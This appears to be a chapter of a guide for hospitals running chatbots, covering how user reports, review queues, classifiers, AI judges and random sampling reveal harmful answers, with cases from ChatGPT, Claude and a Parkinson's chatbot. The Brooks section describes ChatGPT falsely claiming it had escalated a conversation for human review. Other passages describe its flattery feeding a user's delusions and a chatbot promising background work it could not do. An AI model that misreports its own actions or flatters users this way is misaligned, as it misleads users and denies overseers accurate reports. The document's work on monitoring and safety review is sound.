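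Her email goes into the same review queue as reports from the button under each answer. The software gives the email a case number and keeps any conversation it can match to the report from being deleted. It also sends her an acknowledgement with the case number, the time by which someone will read her report, and a phone number in case her father has already missed a dose. The acknowledgement can be automatic as long as it doesn't imply that a person has already read her report.

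Two other patients have reported the chatbot's advice on blood thinners in the same week, so a reviewer merges the three reports into one case. This saves colleagues from investigating the same fault three times and lets them see that the answer was not a one-off. The reviewer keeps all three names on the case. If the software closed the later reports as duplicates, two patients might go unwarned and keep following the advice.

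The reviewer ranks the case by how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen. The hospital might set its deadlines like this:

| Possible harm | Could happen within two days | Could happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Advice to stop a blood thinner before Thursday: one hour | Advice that a six-week cough needs no appointment: same working day |
| Minor | Wrong building for tomorrow's appointment: same working day | Outdated visiting hours for a ward that reopens next month: two weeks |

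The software assigns the case to a named pharmacist, because a case assigned to a whole team can sit unread while each member assumes someone else has it. The pharmacist blocks the chatbot from answering questions about stopping medicines and phones all three patients. None has stopped taking their medicine yet, so the pharmacist classifies the event as a near miss.

The daughter gets a reply explaining what staff found and changed. If the pharmacist had found nothing wrong, the daughter could have appealed to a second reviewer not involved in the first decision. The hospital also learns from successful appeals which kinds of report its staff tend to misjudge.

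Finally, the pharmacist opens a near-miss record, and the owner of the matching row in the hazard register reconsiders how likely that hazard is. Some reports belong in the register even when the chatbot's answer was correct, because wording that three patients misunderstand in the same way is a hazard.

### Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Nolan (2025), *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, ChatGPT had encouraged him for about three weeks, in a conversation of more than a million words and 300 hours. He gave up these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

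Brooks then told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about this. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for review. When he asked whether that was true, it insisted that it was. A few hours later it described the conversation as "marked for human review" and as a "high-severity incident".

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) explains in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that all these claims were false. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether software had flagged a conversation. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and still found the claims convincing enough to check.

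Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. A more trusting user would have assumed the company already knew and not written. He described severe psychological effects, warned that others might be hurt, and offered the full transcripts. After an automated exchange, he got instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it stored.

Brooks replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for the trust and safety team or the legal team. The next message explained in generic terms why chatbots make things up and suggested pressing the thumbs-down button on bad answers. Clicking that button can influence how OpenAI trains a later model, but nobody would learn from it what had happened to him. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again nobody engaged with the details.

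Adler acknowledges that OpenAI's difficulty was partly scale. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025. If one in 1,000 of them wrote to support each week, and each message took six minutes to read, OpenAI would need around 2,700 people reading 30 hours a week. Some automatic sorting is unavoidable. But Brooks had used the words "psychological harm" and named the teams he wanted, so even a crude keyword search could have moved his message out of the general queue.

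The hospital can prevent the false promise more easily than the bad replies. It could give its chatbot a working report function that returns a case number only after the queue has stored the report. Otherwise, the system prompt should state that the chatbot can't file reports and instruct it to direct users to the button. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them accurately. Before each release, the hospital's engineers could ask "Have you reported this?" 200 times at the end of long conversations in which the user is upset, and count the false answers.

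### Flags that nobody read

OpenAI had software that might have flagged Brooks's conversation before he complained. In March 2025, the company and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to study emotional well-being in ChatGPT conversations. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's transcripts. In a sample of 200 messages, they marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming that the user was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

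Adler picked a conversation already known to have gone badly, so these figures don't show how many harmless conversations the classifiers would flag. Measuring that would require running the same classifiers on ordinary conversations, since a chatbot may also agree often with someone planning a birthday party.

Zeff found it unclear whether OpenAI was using such classifiers on live conversations at the time. Adler said in an interview with Nolan that he thought the company had the tools but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

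The New York Times investigation supports Adler on the second point. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so even if a perfect classifier had flagged them, no team would have been assigned to review them.

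Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems scored every message he sent and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that the systems never stopped a conversation.

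OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company argued that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken the terms of use and deliberately worked around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. His family disputes this account and accuses the company of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

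The figures are useful for designing review queues even though the dispute over cause is unsettled. If they are right, a rule that sent reviewers only messages scoring above 90 per cent would have left out 354 of the 377. The last photograph Raine uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0 per cent, according to the complaint. The pattern over time was much clearer than any single score, and a queue that grouped flags by user could have shown that one teenager's weekly count had risen about eightfold in four months.

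OpenAI's main defence points to another useful signal, which is repeated referrals to a helpline. If a chatbot has to keep referring the same person, the advice probably isn't working. The hospital could put a patient's conversations in the queue after the third referral in a month, even if the individual messages have low scores.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, described human review only for users who appeared to be planning to harm others. For users at risk of harming themselves, the company relied on the model's training, automatic blocking and referrals to helplines. It admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the model's safety training could weaken in long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by November the company was searching for discussions of suicide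 and self-harm, and that parents could get alerts if their children indicated plans to hurt themselves.

### Seventy hours of reading

Searching chatbot conversations for signs of distress produces more flags for people to review. Suppose the hospital receives 200 user reports about its chatbot each week and its software generates another 500 flags. If each takes six minutes to review, staff will spend 70 hours a week reviewing them.

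That covers only a first reading. If 35 of the items each need another hour for a phone call or a search of past conversations, the total rises to 105 hours. If pharmacists and nurses do this extra work, a reviewer might manage 30 hours of reading a week, or 300 items, after meetings, training and breaks.

Two reviewers can therefore read 600 items a week, 100 fewer than arrive. After ten weeks, 1,000 items are waiting. If the reviewers take the oldest first, a new report waits 1,000 ÷ 600 weeks, or about 12 days. After half a year the wait is more than four weeks, even though the hospital has no more patients and the reviewers work as fast as before. Any backlog of this kind grows each week by the difference between arrivals and capacity, and the wait is the backlog divided by weekly capacity.

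Hiring just enough staff for an average week would not solve the problem, because a busy week leaves items unread and reviewers can't make up for it with spare hours from an earlier, quiet week. A third reviewer raises capacity to 900 items a week, which leaves room for 200 extra items in a normal week. Even then, if a bad update produces 1,000 extra flags in one week, 800 items remain unread at the end of it. The team needs four more weeks to catch up, so review is slowest when the chatbot is performing worst.

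While a backlog lasts, the order of the queue decides who gets help. Suppose seven of each week's 700 items are urgent, and the first sorting recognises five of them. The other two look routine, perhaps because a patient mentioned taking too many tablets in the middle of a complaint about parking. This is what happens to them with two reviewers and a backlog of 1,000:

| Order of reading | The five recognised cases | The two that look routine | Ordinary complaints |
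|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | About 12 days | About 12 days | About 12 days |
| Most serious first | Same day | Weeks, or never | Weeks, or never |
| One-minute look at everything, then most serious first | Same day | Same day if the reader spots the tablets | Some get only the one-minute look |

Reading the oldest cases first could leave a patient in danger for 12 days, although it looks fair. Reading the most serious first helps five of the seven, but the other two may never be read because newer cases keep being placed ahead of them.

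The third method slows the reviewers less than it seems to. A one-minute look at all 700 items takes just under 12 hours, which leaves about 48 hours for the remaining five minutes per item. The reviewers can finish 580 items, only 20 fewer than before, and will have glanced at the other 120. The hospital could also move items up the queue as they age, and have reviewers read a random 20 of the lowest-ranked items each week to check how many were ranked wrongly.

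Managers can shrink the backlog more easily by raising the threshold for flags, closing old items automatically or making the report button harder to find, but none of these makes patients safer. The hospital should therefore record how many items it closed unread and how long the oldest urgent item waited, as well as the length of the queue. Most flags are false alarms, so some cuts may be sensible, but someone should check a sample of what they remove.

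### People who do not complain

The reports in the queue come from an unusual group of users who noticed a problem, attributed it to the chatbot, found the report button and were willing to describe the problem to a stranger.

Some of the people at greatest risk were delighted with ChatGPT. In March 2025, a month before the flattering update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from users who felt that the chatbot understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to the behaviour. A system that sorted emails into complaints and praise would probably have filed these as praise.

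People with delusions may also not recognise that anything is wrong. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts of harm that a support group, the Human Line Project, had collected through an online form. Ninety came from someone other than the user, most often a close relative or partner. About 60 per cent of those 90 accounts described a loss of insight, meaning the user no longer recognised the beliefs as a sign of illness, compared with about 22 per cent of the 95 accounts by users themselves.

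That gap may arise because people without insight don't report, or because relatives write only about the worst cases. The sample doesn't show which explanation is right, and it can't show how common such harm is because everyone in it chose to report harm. The gap is still a strong argument for letting relatives report. Four of the accounts described deaths by suicide, and all four came from someone other than the user. Adam Raine's parents learned of his conversations only by searching his devices after he died.

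Other people stay quiet out of shame. A patient who asked the hospital's chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection may not want to put their name on a complaint about its answer. Brooks came away worrying that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, and many people in his position would not want to send the transcripts to a company. Allowing anonymous reports would help, although the hospital then couldn't phone the patient back.

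The largest group is probably people who never find out that the answer was wrong. Patients who went to the closed clinic discovered the error when they arrived, but a patient who gets bad advice about a cough may never discover it. The hospital therefore can't use reports alone to work out how many conversations go wrong. It also has to check a sample of conversations that nobody complained about.

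A form for relatives should ask what they have seen, such as lost sleep, withdrawal from friends or a belief that the chatbot is alive. Staff can accept this information without revealing anything from the patient's conversations. They will still need to interpret the answers. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, pairs of raters with clinical experience agreed only 71 per cent of the time on whether an account described delusions, before a third rater settled their disagreements.

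### Looking for patterns across reports

If ten hospital reviewers each handle one complaint about a chatbot's advice on doses for children, each may correct one answer and miss the fault behind all ten. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. Anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience at any time, an administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger action agreed in advance.

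Dai and colleagues' model is the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. One report of heart inflammation proves little, since people also get it without a vaccine, so investigators look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. With Covid-19 vaccines, doctors first noticed heart inflammation in individual patients, and later analysis of the reports suggested that the raised risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that the system could have confirmed this sooner if someone had routinely broken the reports down by age and sex.

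They contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaints database. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling trends in the database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from it. The database is designed mainly to settle complaints one at a time.

Suppose the hospital normally gets two reports a week about medicine doses, and one week it gets seven. If reports arrive independently at the usual rate, the chance of seven or more in a week is about 0.45 per cent, so the increase deserves a look. But if the hospital checks 20 topics with similar rates every week for a year, it makes 1,040 comparisons and can expect about five alarms by chance alone. Dai and colleagues describe statistical tests for data that keep arriving, which limit the risk of false alarms over the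 whole period. A small hospital might reasonably accept five false alarms a year instead of using these tests.

The AI company, a hospital or an outside body could run the scheme. The company knows exactly when it changed the model and can undo the change, but it can ignore embarrassing results. A hospital can change its own guidance and press its supplier for a fix. An outside body is more independent, but it sees little beyond the reports, can't fix anything and may run out of funding. For mental health, *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which people report side effects of medicines to the regulator, the MHRA. That would give relatives like those who wrote to the Human Line Project an official place to send reports, whichever chatbot was involved.

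Social media already combines complaints to some extent. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI withdrew the flattering update so quickly partly because funny screenshots spread on X and showed that everyone had the same problem. Reddit threads from around the same time described much more serious delusions, but as individual stories, and they prompted no comparable response. Complaints about faults that affect few people, or that aren't funny, need a better way of being combined.

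The proposal remains largely untested for AI, and Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use. They also warn that organised groups could flood such a scheme with false reports, and that people may not know it exists or may find reporting too much trouble. Like every reporting scheme, it would miss users who have delusions but are content with the chatbot, because they would not file reports. It also would not have helped Brooks on the day he wrote, because it looks for patterns across many reports and he needed a person to read his.

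### A protected channel for researchers

Outside researchers look for faults, so they can find ones that users don't notice. OpenAI answered Adler directly about ChatGPT's false promises, but gave Brooks, who had suffered from them, advice on personalisation. Adler was a former OpenAI employee with professional standing. A researcher without such contacts may have only the general support form.

The usual remedy, flaw disclosure, comes from computer security. An organisation publishes an address for reports and rules for testing, and promises not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow the rules. The promise matters because a good test often involves getting a chatbot to misbehave, which its terms of use may forbid. OpenAI's lawyers cited a breach of its terms against a teenager who had died, and a cautious researcher could easily conclude that publishing a test that also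 breached them was too risky.

The hospital's rules might allow researchers to invent patients and symptoms but not to seek real patients' records or overload the booking system. A report would state the exact messages, the date, the number of attempts and how many of them produced the fault. A dangerous reply that appears in 1 of 500 attempts needs a different response from one that appears in 400, and a screenshot would not show the difference. The hospital would confirm receipt within two working days and agree a date after which the researcher may publish.

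If the fault lies in the rented model, the hospital has to pass the report on to the AI company. A new filter would protect the hospital's own patients but not those of other hospitals that rent the same model. The AI company can warn every hospital that rents it, provided it accepts reports from deployers instead of referring them to its help pages.

Dai and colleagues consider flaw disclosure a good start but too narrow on its own. Programmes that pay for reports are usually meant to fix one fault at a time, and invited testers often work before release, so neither shows how a problem builds up among ordinary users. Outsiders also can't force a company to fix a fault. In one study, volunteers used a Mozilla browser extension to collect YouTube recommendations they regretted, and the study found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether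 it had changed its software as a result.

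## Estimating how often conversations go wrong (late 2025 to 2026)

To find out how many bad answers go unreported, staff have to estimate each problem's prevalence, meaning the share of all conversations or users it affects. OpenAI published such estimates for all of ChatGPT in October 2025, though earlier that year it had not been searching conversations for signs of distress.

### What OpenAI counted

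OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three problems. For each, the company wrote a detailed guide to what the problem looks like in a conversation, reviewed its definitions with outside clinicians, and estimated what percentage of live traffic fitted them. The third column below applies these percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure from ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

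| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

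One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The definitions also leave people out. The first row counts possible emergencies, and a user like Brooks, who held one elaborate false belief for three weeks, might not have been included.

These percentages describe the state of the users. They don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, or how often it responded badly. OpenAI published only relative changes in the rate of bad responses. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable responses in live traffic by 65 per cent for the first two problems and by about 80 per cent for the third, compared with the version of 15 August. A cut of 65 per cent could mean a fall from 30 per cent to 10.5, or from 3 per cent to 1.05. If each of the 1.2 million users in the second row got one crucial reply a week, 126,000 people would still get a bad one each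 week in the first case, and 12,600 would in the second.

In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model's responses met OpenAI's standards 91 per cent of the time. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Many readers still took the remaining 9 per cent for the missing failure rate in ordinary use, and ABC7 News reported it as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. The real rate could be much lower, though it could also be higher for kinds of conversation that the test left out.

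### Why rare problems are hard to count

OpenAI called its figures initial estimates that might change materially, and explained that small differences in method can greatly affect the estimate when a problem is this rare. An example with invented error rates shows why. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning. A program that catches 80 per cent of them finds 120. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, that adds about 100 people, and the estimate is 0.22 per cent instead of 0.15. If it wrongly flags two in 1,000, the estimate is 0.32 per cent. A test on a few hundred conversations could easily fail to distinguish the two programs.

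An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them. In the first case, subtracting the 100 false alarms from the 220 marked users leaves 120, and dividing by 0.8 gives the true 150. In its post, OpenAI mentions the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases, but it doesn't give either error rate or a margin of error, or say whether it corrected its figures for these errors. The figures are therefore best read as orders of magnitude. The first row can safely be read as hundreds of thousands of people a week, but not as exactly 560,000.

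The post does include a figure for agreement among clinicians, but it covers only their judgments of ChatGPT's answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' responses and agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The prevalence estimates depend on how well experts would agree on which users were in danger, which this figure does not measure.

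Seven months later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported better test results but no new prevalence figures. It did point out that signs of danger can build up over several conversations that each look harmless alone, so a count that treats conversations separately can miss them. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs, and OpenAI reports that on its current default model these notes improved safe responses by 39 per cent in tests about suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations. Reviewers estimating prevalence also need to see earlier conversations. If a patient tells the hospital's chatbot on Monday that life is too much and on Thursday asks for a larger supply of sleeping pills, a reviewer who sees only Thursday's conversation would probably mark it as routine.

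### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Anthropic looked for a different kind of trouble. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. By this they mean a risk that the chatbot leads users to a distorted view of reality, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, which would be roughly 1,150 of those in the study. For distorted actions, BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives 1 in 6,000. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, according to the conference abstract of *Who’s in Charge?*

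Anthropic's one in 1,300, or 0.077 per cent, is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent for psychosis and mania, although the figures are close. OpenAI counted users with symptoms, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot's influence might do harm. Even for the same problem, the share of users and the share of conversations can differ greatly. If every user has ten conversations a week and 0.077 per cent of conversations are bad, about 0.77 per cent of users have at least one bad conversation when these are spread at random. If the bad conversations all belong to people whose every conversation is bad, the share of users is only 0.077 per cent. If a company published only one of the two rates, readers could work out the other only to within a factor of ten.

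The study also gives the best reason so far not to rely on users' own ratings. According to The Decoder, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on the chatbot's value judgments or suggestions, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who had apparently acted on false beliefs kept rating their conversations favourably.

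### Software that reads the conversations

No group of people could read 1.5 million conversations for such a study, so companies use AI judges, which are language models that read conversations and classify or score them. Anthropic's Clio was an early large system of this kind, designed to find uses and problems that nobody had thought to look for (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

In Clio, a model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm uses these to group the descriptions, and a second model gives each group a title and a summary. Analysts then browse the groups, from broad headings down to narrow ones. When the researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations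 whose topics they knew, it assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, the hospital could sort a week's conversations for $25, whereas staff would need 2,500 hours to read them.

Recognising harm is harder than sorting conversations by topic, so Anthropic added a step. A model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each group's average score with how often Anthropic's existing safety software had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements were more useful because they showed where the software made mistakes. It had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had flagged only 31 per cent of a group of unrestricted role-play conversations on sensitive themes. It had also wrongly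 flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A company that read only its flagged conversations would have reviewed some harmless ones and missed many of the explicit translations.

Clio has four protections for privacy. The model that describes conversations and the model that summarises groups both leave out private details. The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes summaries that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the groups that analysts would see. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used invented patients and a local copy of Clio to show that medical details can leak despite such layered protections.

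Privacy protections can hide safety problems. If the hospital discarded every group of fewer than 50 conversations, it would miss the three patients whom its chatbot told to stop taking blood thinners. Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group size and the final check when it uses Clio to enforce its rules, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is of little use for a single extreme case because it finds patterns across many conversations.

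In spring 2026, three outside research institutions ran their own studies through the tool, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic staff checked every group before sharing it. The data left out business customers and everyone who builds on Claude through its programming interface. A hospital that rents a model therefore can't assume that its patients' conversations go wrong at the rates the provider publishes.

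*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses model judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for users who become more upset, frustrated or discouraged as they go on. The search covers only conversations from users whose settings allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For each conversation, the judge assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes its evidence. Other models then group the diagnoses. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and deliver later, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet program that deleted all the user's data.

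Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. They are therefore useful for finding new kinds of fault, but a poor basis for estimating how often faults occur. If the mood worsens in 5 per cent of conversations, and 2 per cent of these break a rule compared with 1 per cent of the rest, then over 90 per cent of the violations are in conversations where the mood did not worsen. Reviewing only the conversations where it did would be especially likely to miss flattery, which tends to please users.

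### How far judges agree with clinicians

Sheahan compared the judges' severity scores, which run from 0 to 7, with those of human experts. Newer models' scores were closer to the experts', and these models found more of the real problems. Sheahan concludes that even OpenAI's o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for the job. The test set contained more bad behaviour than live traffic, so the results can be used to rank the judges but not to estimate how many false alarms they would raise in a normal week.

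*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison, using VERA-MH, an open-source test in which one language model plays a user who may be at risk of suicide and another judges the chatbot's responses. The researchers generated 90 conversations. Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help. Four AI judges then rated the conversations on the same points.

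The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority verdict. The other three judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82. GPT-4o's higher score doesn't mean it is better than a clinician, because a majority verdict is less affected by individual mistakes and so is easier to agree with than a single person. When the researchers treated the judge as one more member of the panel, agreement was 0.76, about the same as without it.

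For safety, the worst cases matter more than the overall score. The clinicians' majority gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm", and each judge matched between 82 and 90 of them (77 to 85 per cent). Each judge therefore rated roughly one in five of the most serious failures as milder. Running the same judge again would recover few of these, because each judge gave almost identical ratings over five runs (alpha 0.92 to 0.98). Ratings varied more between judges than between runs of the same judge, so a second judge from a different company is more likely to catch what the first one missed. Bentley and colleagues recommend combining several judges.

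The clinicians whose ratings serve as the human standard disagreed on about a quarter of them. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician saw best practice where another saw high potential for harm. All six worked for the same company, Spring Health, and had trained on the form, so clinicians without that shared background might disagree more often.

Real conversations are probably harder to judge than the simulated ones, which stopped at 20 turns or 4,000 words. Brooks's ran to more than a million words. Clinicians found the way the simulated users communicated only somewhat realistic. The judge appeared to agree better with clinicians when users spoke openly about suicide, though the groups were small. If larger groups show the same pattern, judges are weakest with patients who only hint at it. The hospital should treat the 77 to 85 per cent as a warning that judges miss things,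 and measure its own judge on its own conversations.

### When 300 conversations contain no harm

To measure how often conversations go wrong, people have to read a random sample of them. Suppose the hospital's reviewers read 300 of last week's 50,000 conversations, chosen at random, and find no harm. The rate across all 50,000 could still be above zero.

But the arithmetic is the same as for the 300 chest-pain tests. If 1 per cent of all conversations were harmful, a sample of 300 would have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none. At 2 per cent, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent. Finding no harmful conversations in the sample therefore makes rates much above 1 per cent implausible. A rate just under 1 per cent remains possible, and would mean nearly 500 harmful conversations a week.

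Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three. If a random sample contains no cases, the upper limit for the true rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about three divided by the sample size. The three comes from the 5 per cent, whose natural logarithm is almost exactly −3. At three minutes per conversation, the hospital would get the following limits:

| Conversations read, with no harm found | Upper limit for the rate | Harmful conversations still possible each week | Reading time |
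|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 150 hours |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 25 | 300 hours |

To halve the limit, the hospital has to read twice as many conversations. The last line covers a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 2,000, the fault that a test before release could easily miss. The hospital can't spend 300 hours reading in one week, but it can read 300 conversations a week for 20 weeks and pool them. Pooling works only if the chatbot and its patients stay much the same. After a model update, the earlier conversations are evidence about the old version.

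The formula also assumes that the sample is random. Software should draw it from the complete records, including conversations that took place at night, were in other languages, or were abandoned by patients after one message. If reviewers take the first 300 conversations on Monday morning, they may read mostly about appointments and miss the messages that worried parents sent on Saturday night.

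### The 49,500 conversations without a flag

Reviewing flagged and unflagged conversations separately is a better design. The hospital's software flags 500 of the week's 50,000 conversations, and staff read all 500. Suppose they confirm harm in 40 of these and find none in a random 1,000 of the other 49,500. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent for the unflagged conversations, or about 150 conversations. The total for the week is therefore at least 40 and could be around 190.

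This is stratified sampling. The analyst divides the conversations into groups, reads a different share of each, and scales each result up to the size of its group. It suits the hospital because it finds all 40 flagged patients, whom staff may need to phone. A plain random sample of 1,500 conversations takes the same amount of reading but would include only one of them on average.

If the reviewers had found two harmful conversations among the 1,000, the best estimate would be 99 among the 49,500, for a total of 139. The flags would then have caught 40 of 139, a recall of 29 per cent. With only two cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to about 360. Even this imprecise estimate would be impossible from the flagged conversations alone, which can be used only to measure how often the software raises a false alarm.

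If staff rely on flags alone, a fault in the flagging software can look like an improvement in the chatbot. Suppose an engineer changes the software and it stops recognising the names of medicines. The next week it flags 300 conversations and staff confirm harm in 15 of them, down from 40, even though patients are getting the same bad advice as before. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged conversations could expose the fault, although with such small numbers it may take several weeks.

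The hospital can refine the design by reading more conversations where it expects harm. Say 4,500 of the week's unflagged conversations mention symptoms or medicines and 45,000 don't. Reviewers read 700 of the first group and 300 of the second, and find seven harmful conversations, all in the first. They have to scale up each group separately because they read a much larger share of the first. Seven in 700 is 1 per cent, which gives an estimate of 45 harmful conversations among the 4,500. Combining the samples would wrongly give 0.7 per cent of all conversations, or almost 350 a week. Reading fewer conversations from the second group loosens the upper limit there, since finding none in 300 is still consistent with as many as 450 harmful conversations. If the hospital's guess about where harm occurs is wrong, it will take longer to find out.

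Reviewers also miss some harmful conversations. If they miss one in five, the upper limit of 150 harmful conversations, based on finding none in a sample of 1,000, rises to about 190. Conversations aren't always independent, either. One anxious patient may ask the same question in 30 of them, and one outdated page may cause errors in a hundred, so the true range of uncertainty is usually wider than the calculated one.

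### A Parkinson's chatbot in Germany

The Parkinson Stiftung, a German non-profit foundation and a small deployer, has tried much of this. In November 2025 it launched jAImes, a free chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease from 221 selected documents. The chatbot's instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend doses or change treatments. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of service.

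An AI model that played no part in running the chatbot read every conversation. It rated 88.6 per cent good, 11 per cent partially adequate and 0.4 per cent inadequate, and flagged 212 for human review. Negative user feedback brought the total to 224. A first reviewer passed 45 of these to two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events. Three involved users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot gave one of these three, who had recently been diagnosed, no crisis contacts, although its instructions required them.

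Without a further check, the study would have reported five critical events in 2,035 conversations, or about 0.25 per cent. But the neurologists also read a random 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the judge had rated good, and found critical errors in four. The chatbot recommended an unsuitable drug for dementia in Parkinson's disease, suggested a drug that is not a first choice for tremor, misstated how long a slow-release medicine works, and mistook one medicine for another.

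The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 4 per cent is 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. If that rate held across all 1,803 conversations, the judge would have missed about 72 critical errors, with a plausible range of 29 to 177. Even the low end is several times the five critical errors found through the flags. Lange and colleagues do not make this projection, and they caution against combining the two counts into a rate for the whole service.

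All four errors the judge missed concerned medicines, while it did pick up conversations about suicide. With so few cases this may be chance, but a likely explanation is that spotting the wrong drug takes specialist knowledge, while recognising despair in a message does not. The judge may have lacked that knowledge as much as the chatbot did. The hospital should therefore have pharmacists read its sample of unflagged conversations about medicines, because general reviewers might pass the same fluent, wrong answers.

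The study has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. Two of the authors are the chatbot's developer and the foundation's president, though neither judged individual conversations. Each neurologist read a different half of the sample, so the study could not measure how often they would have agreed. The sample was limited to 100 conversations because that was all they had time to read. The study counts dangerous answers, not patients harmed, because users were anonymous and nobody could follow them up.

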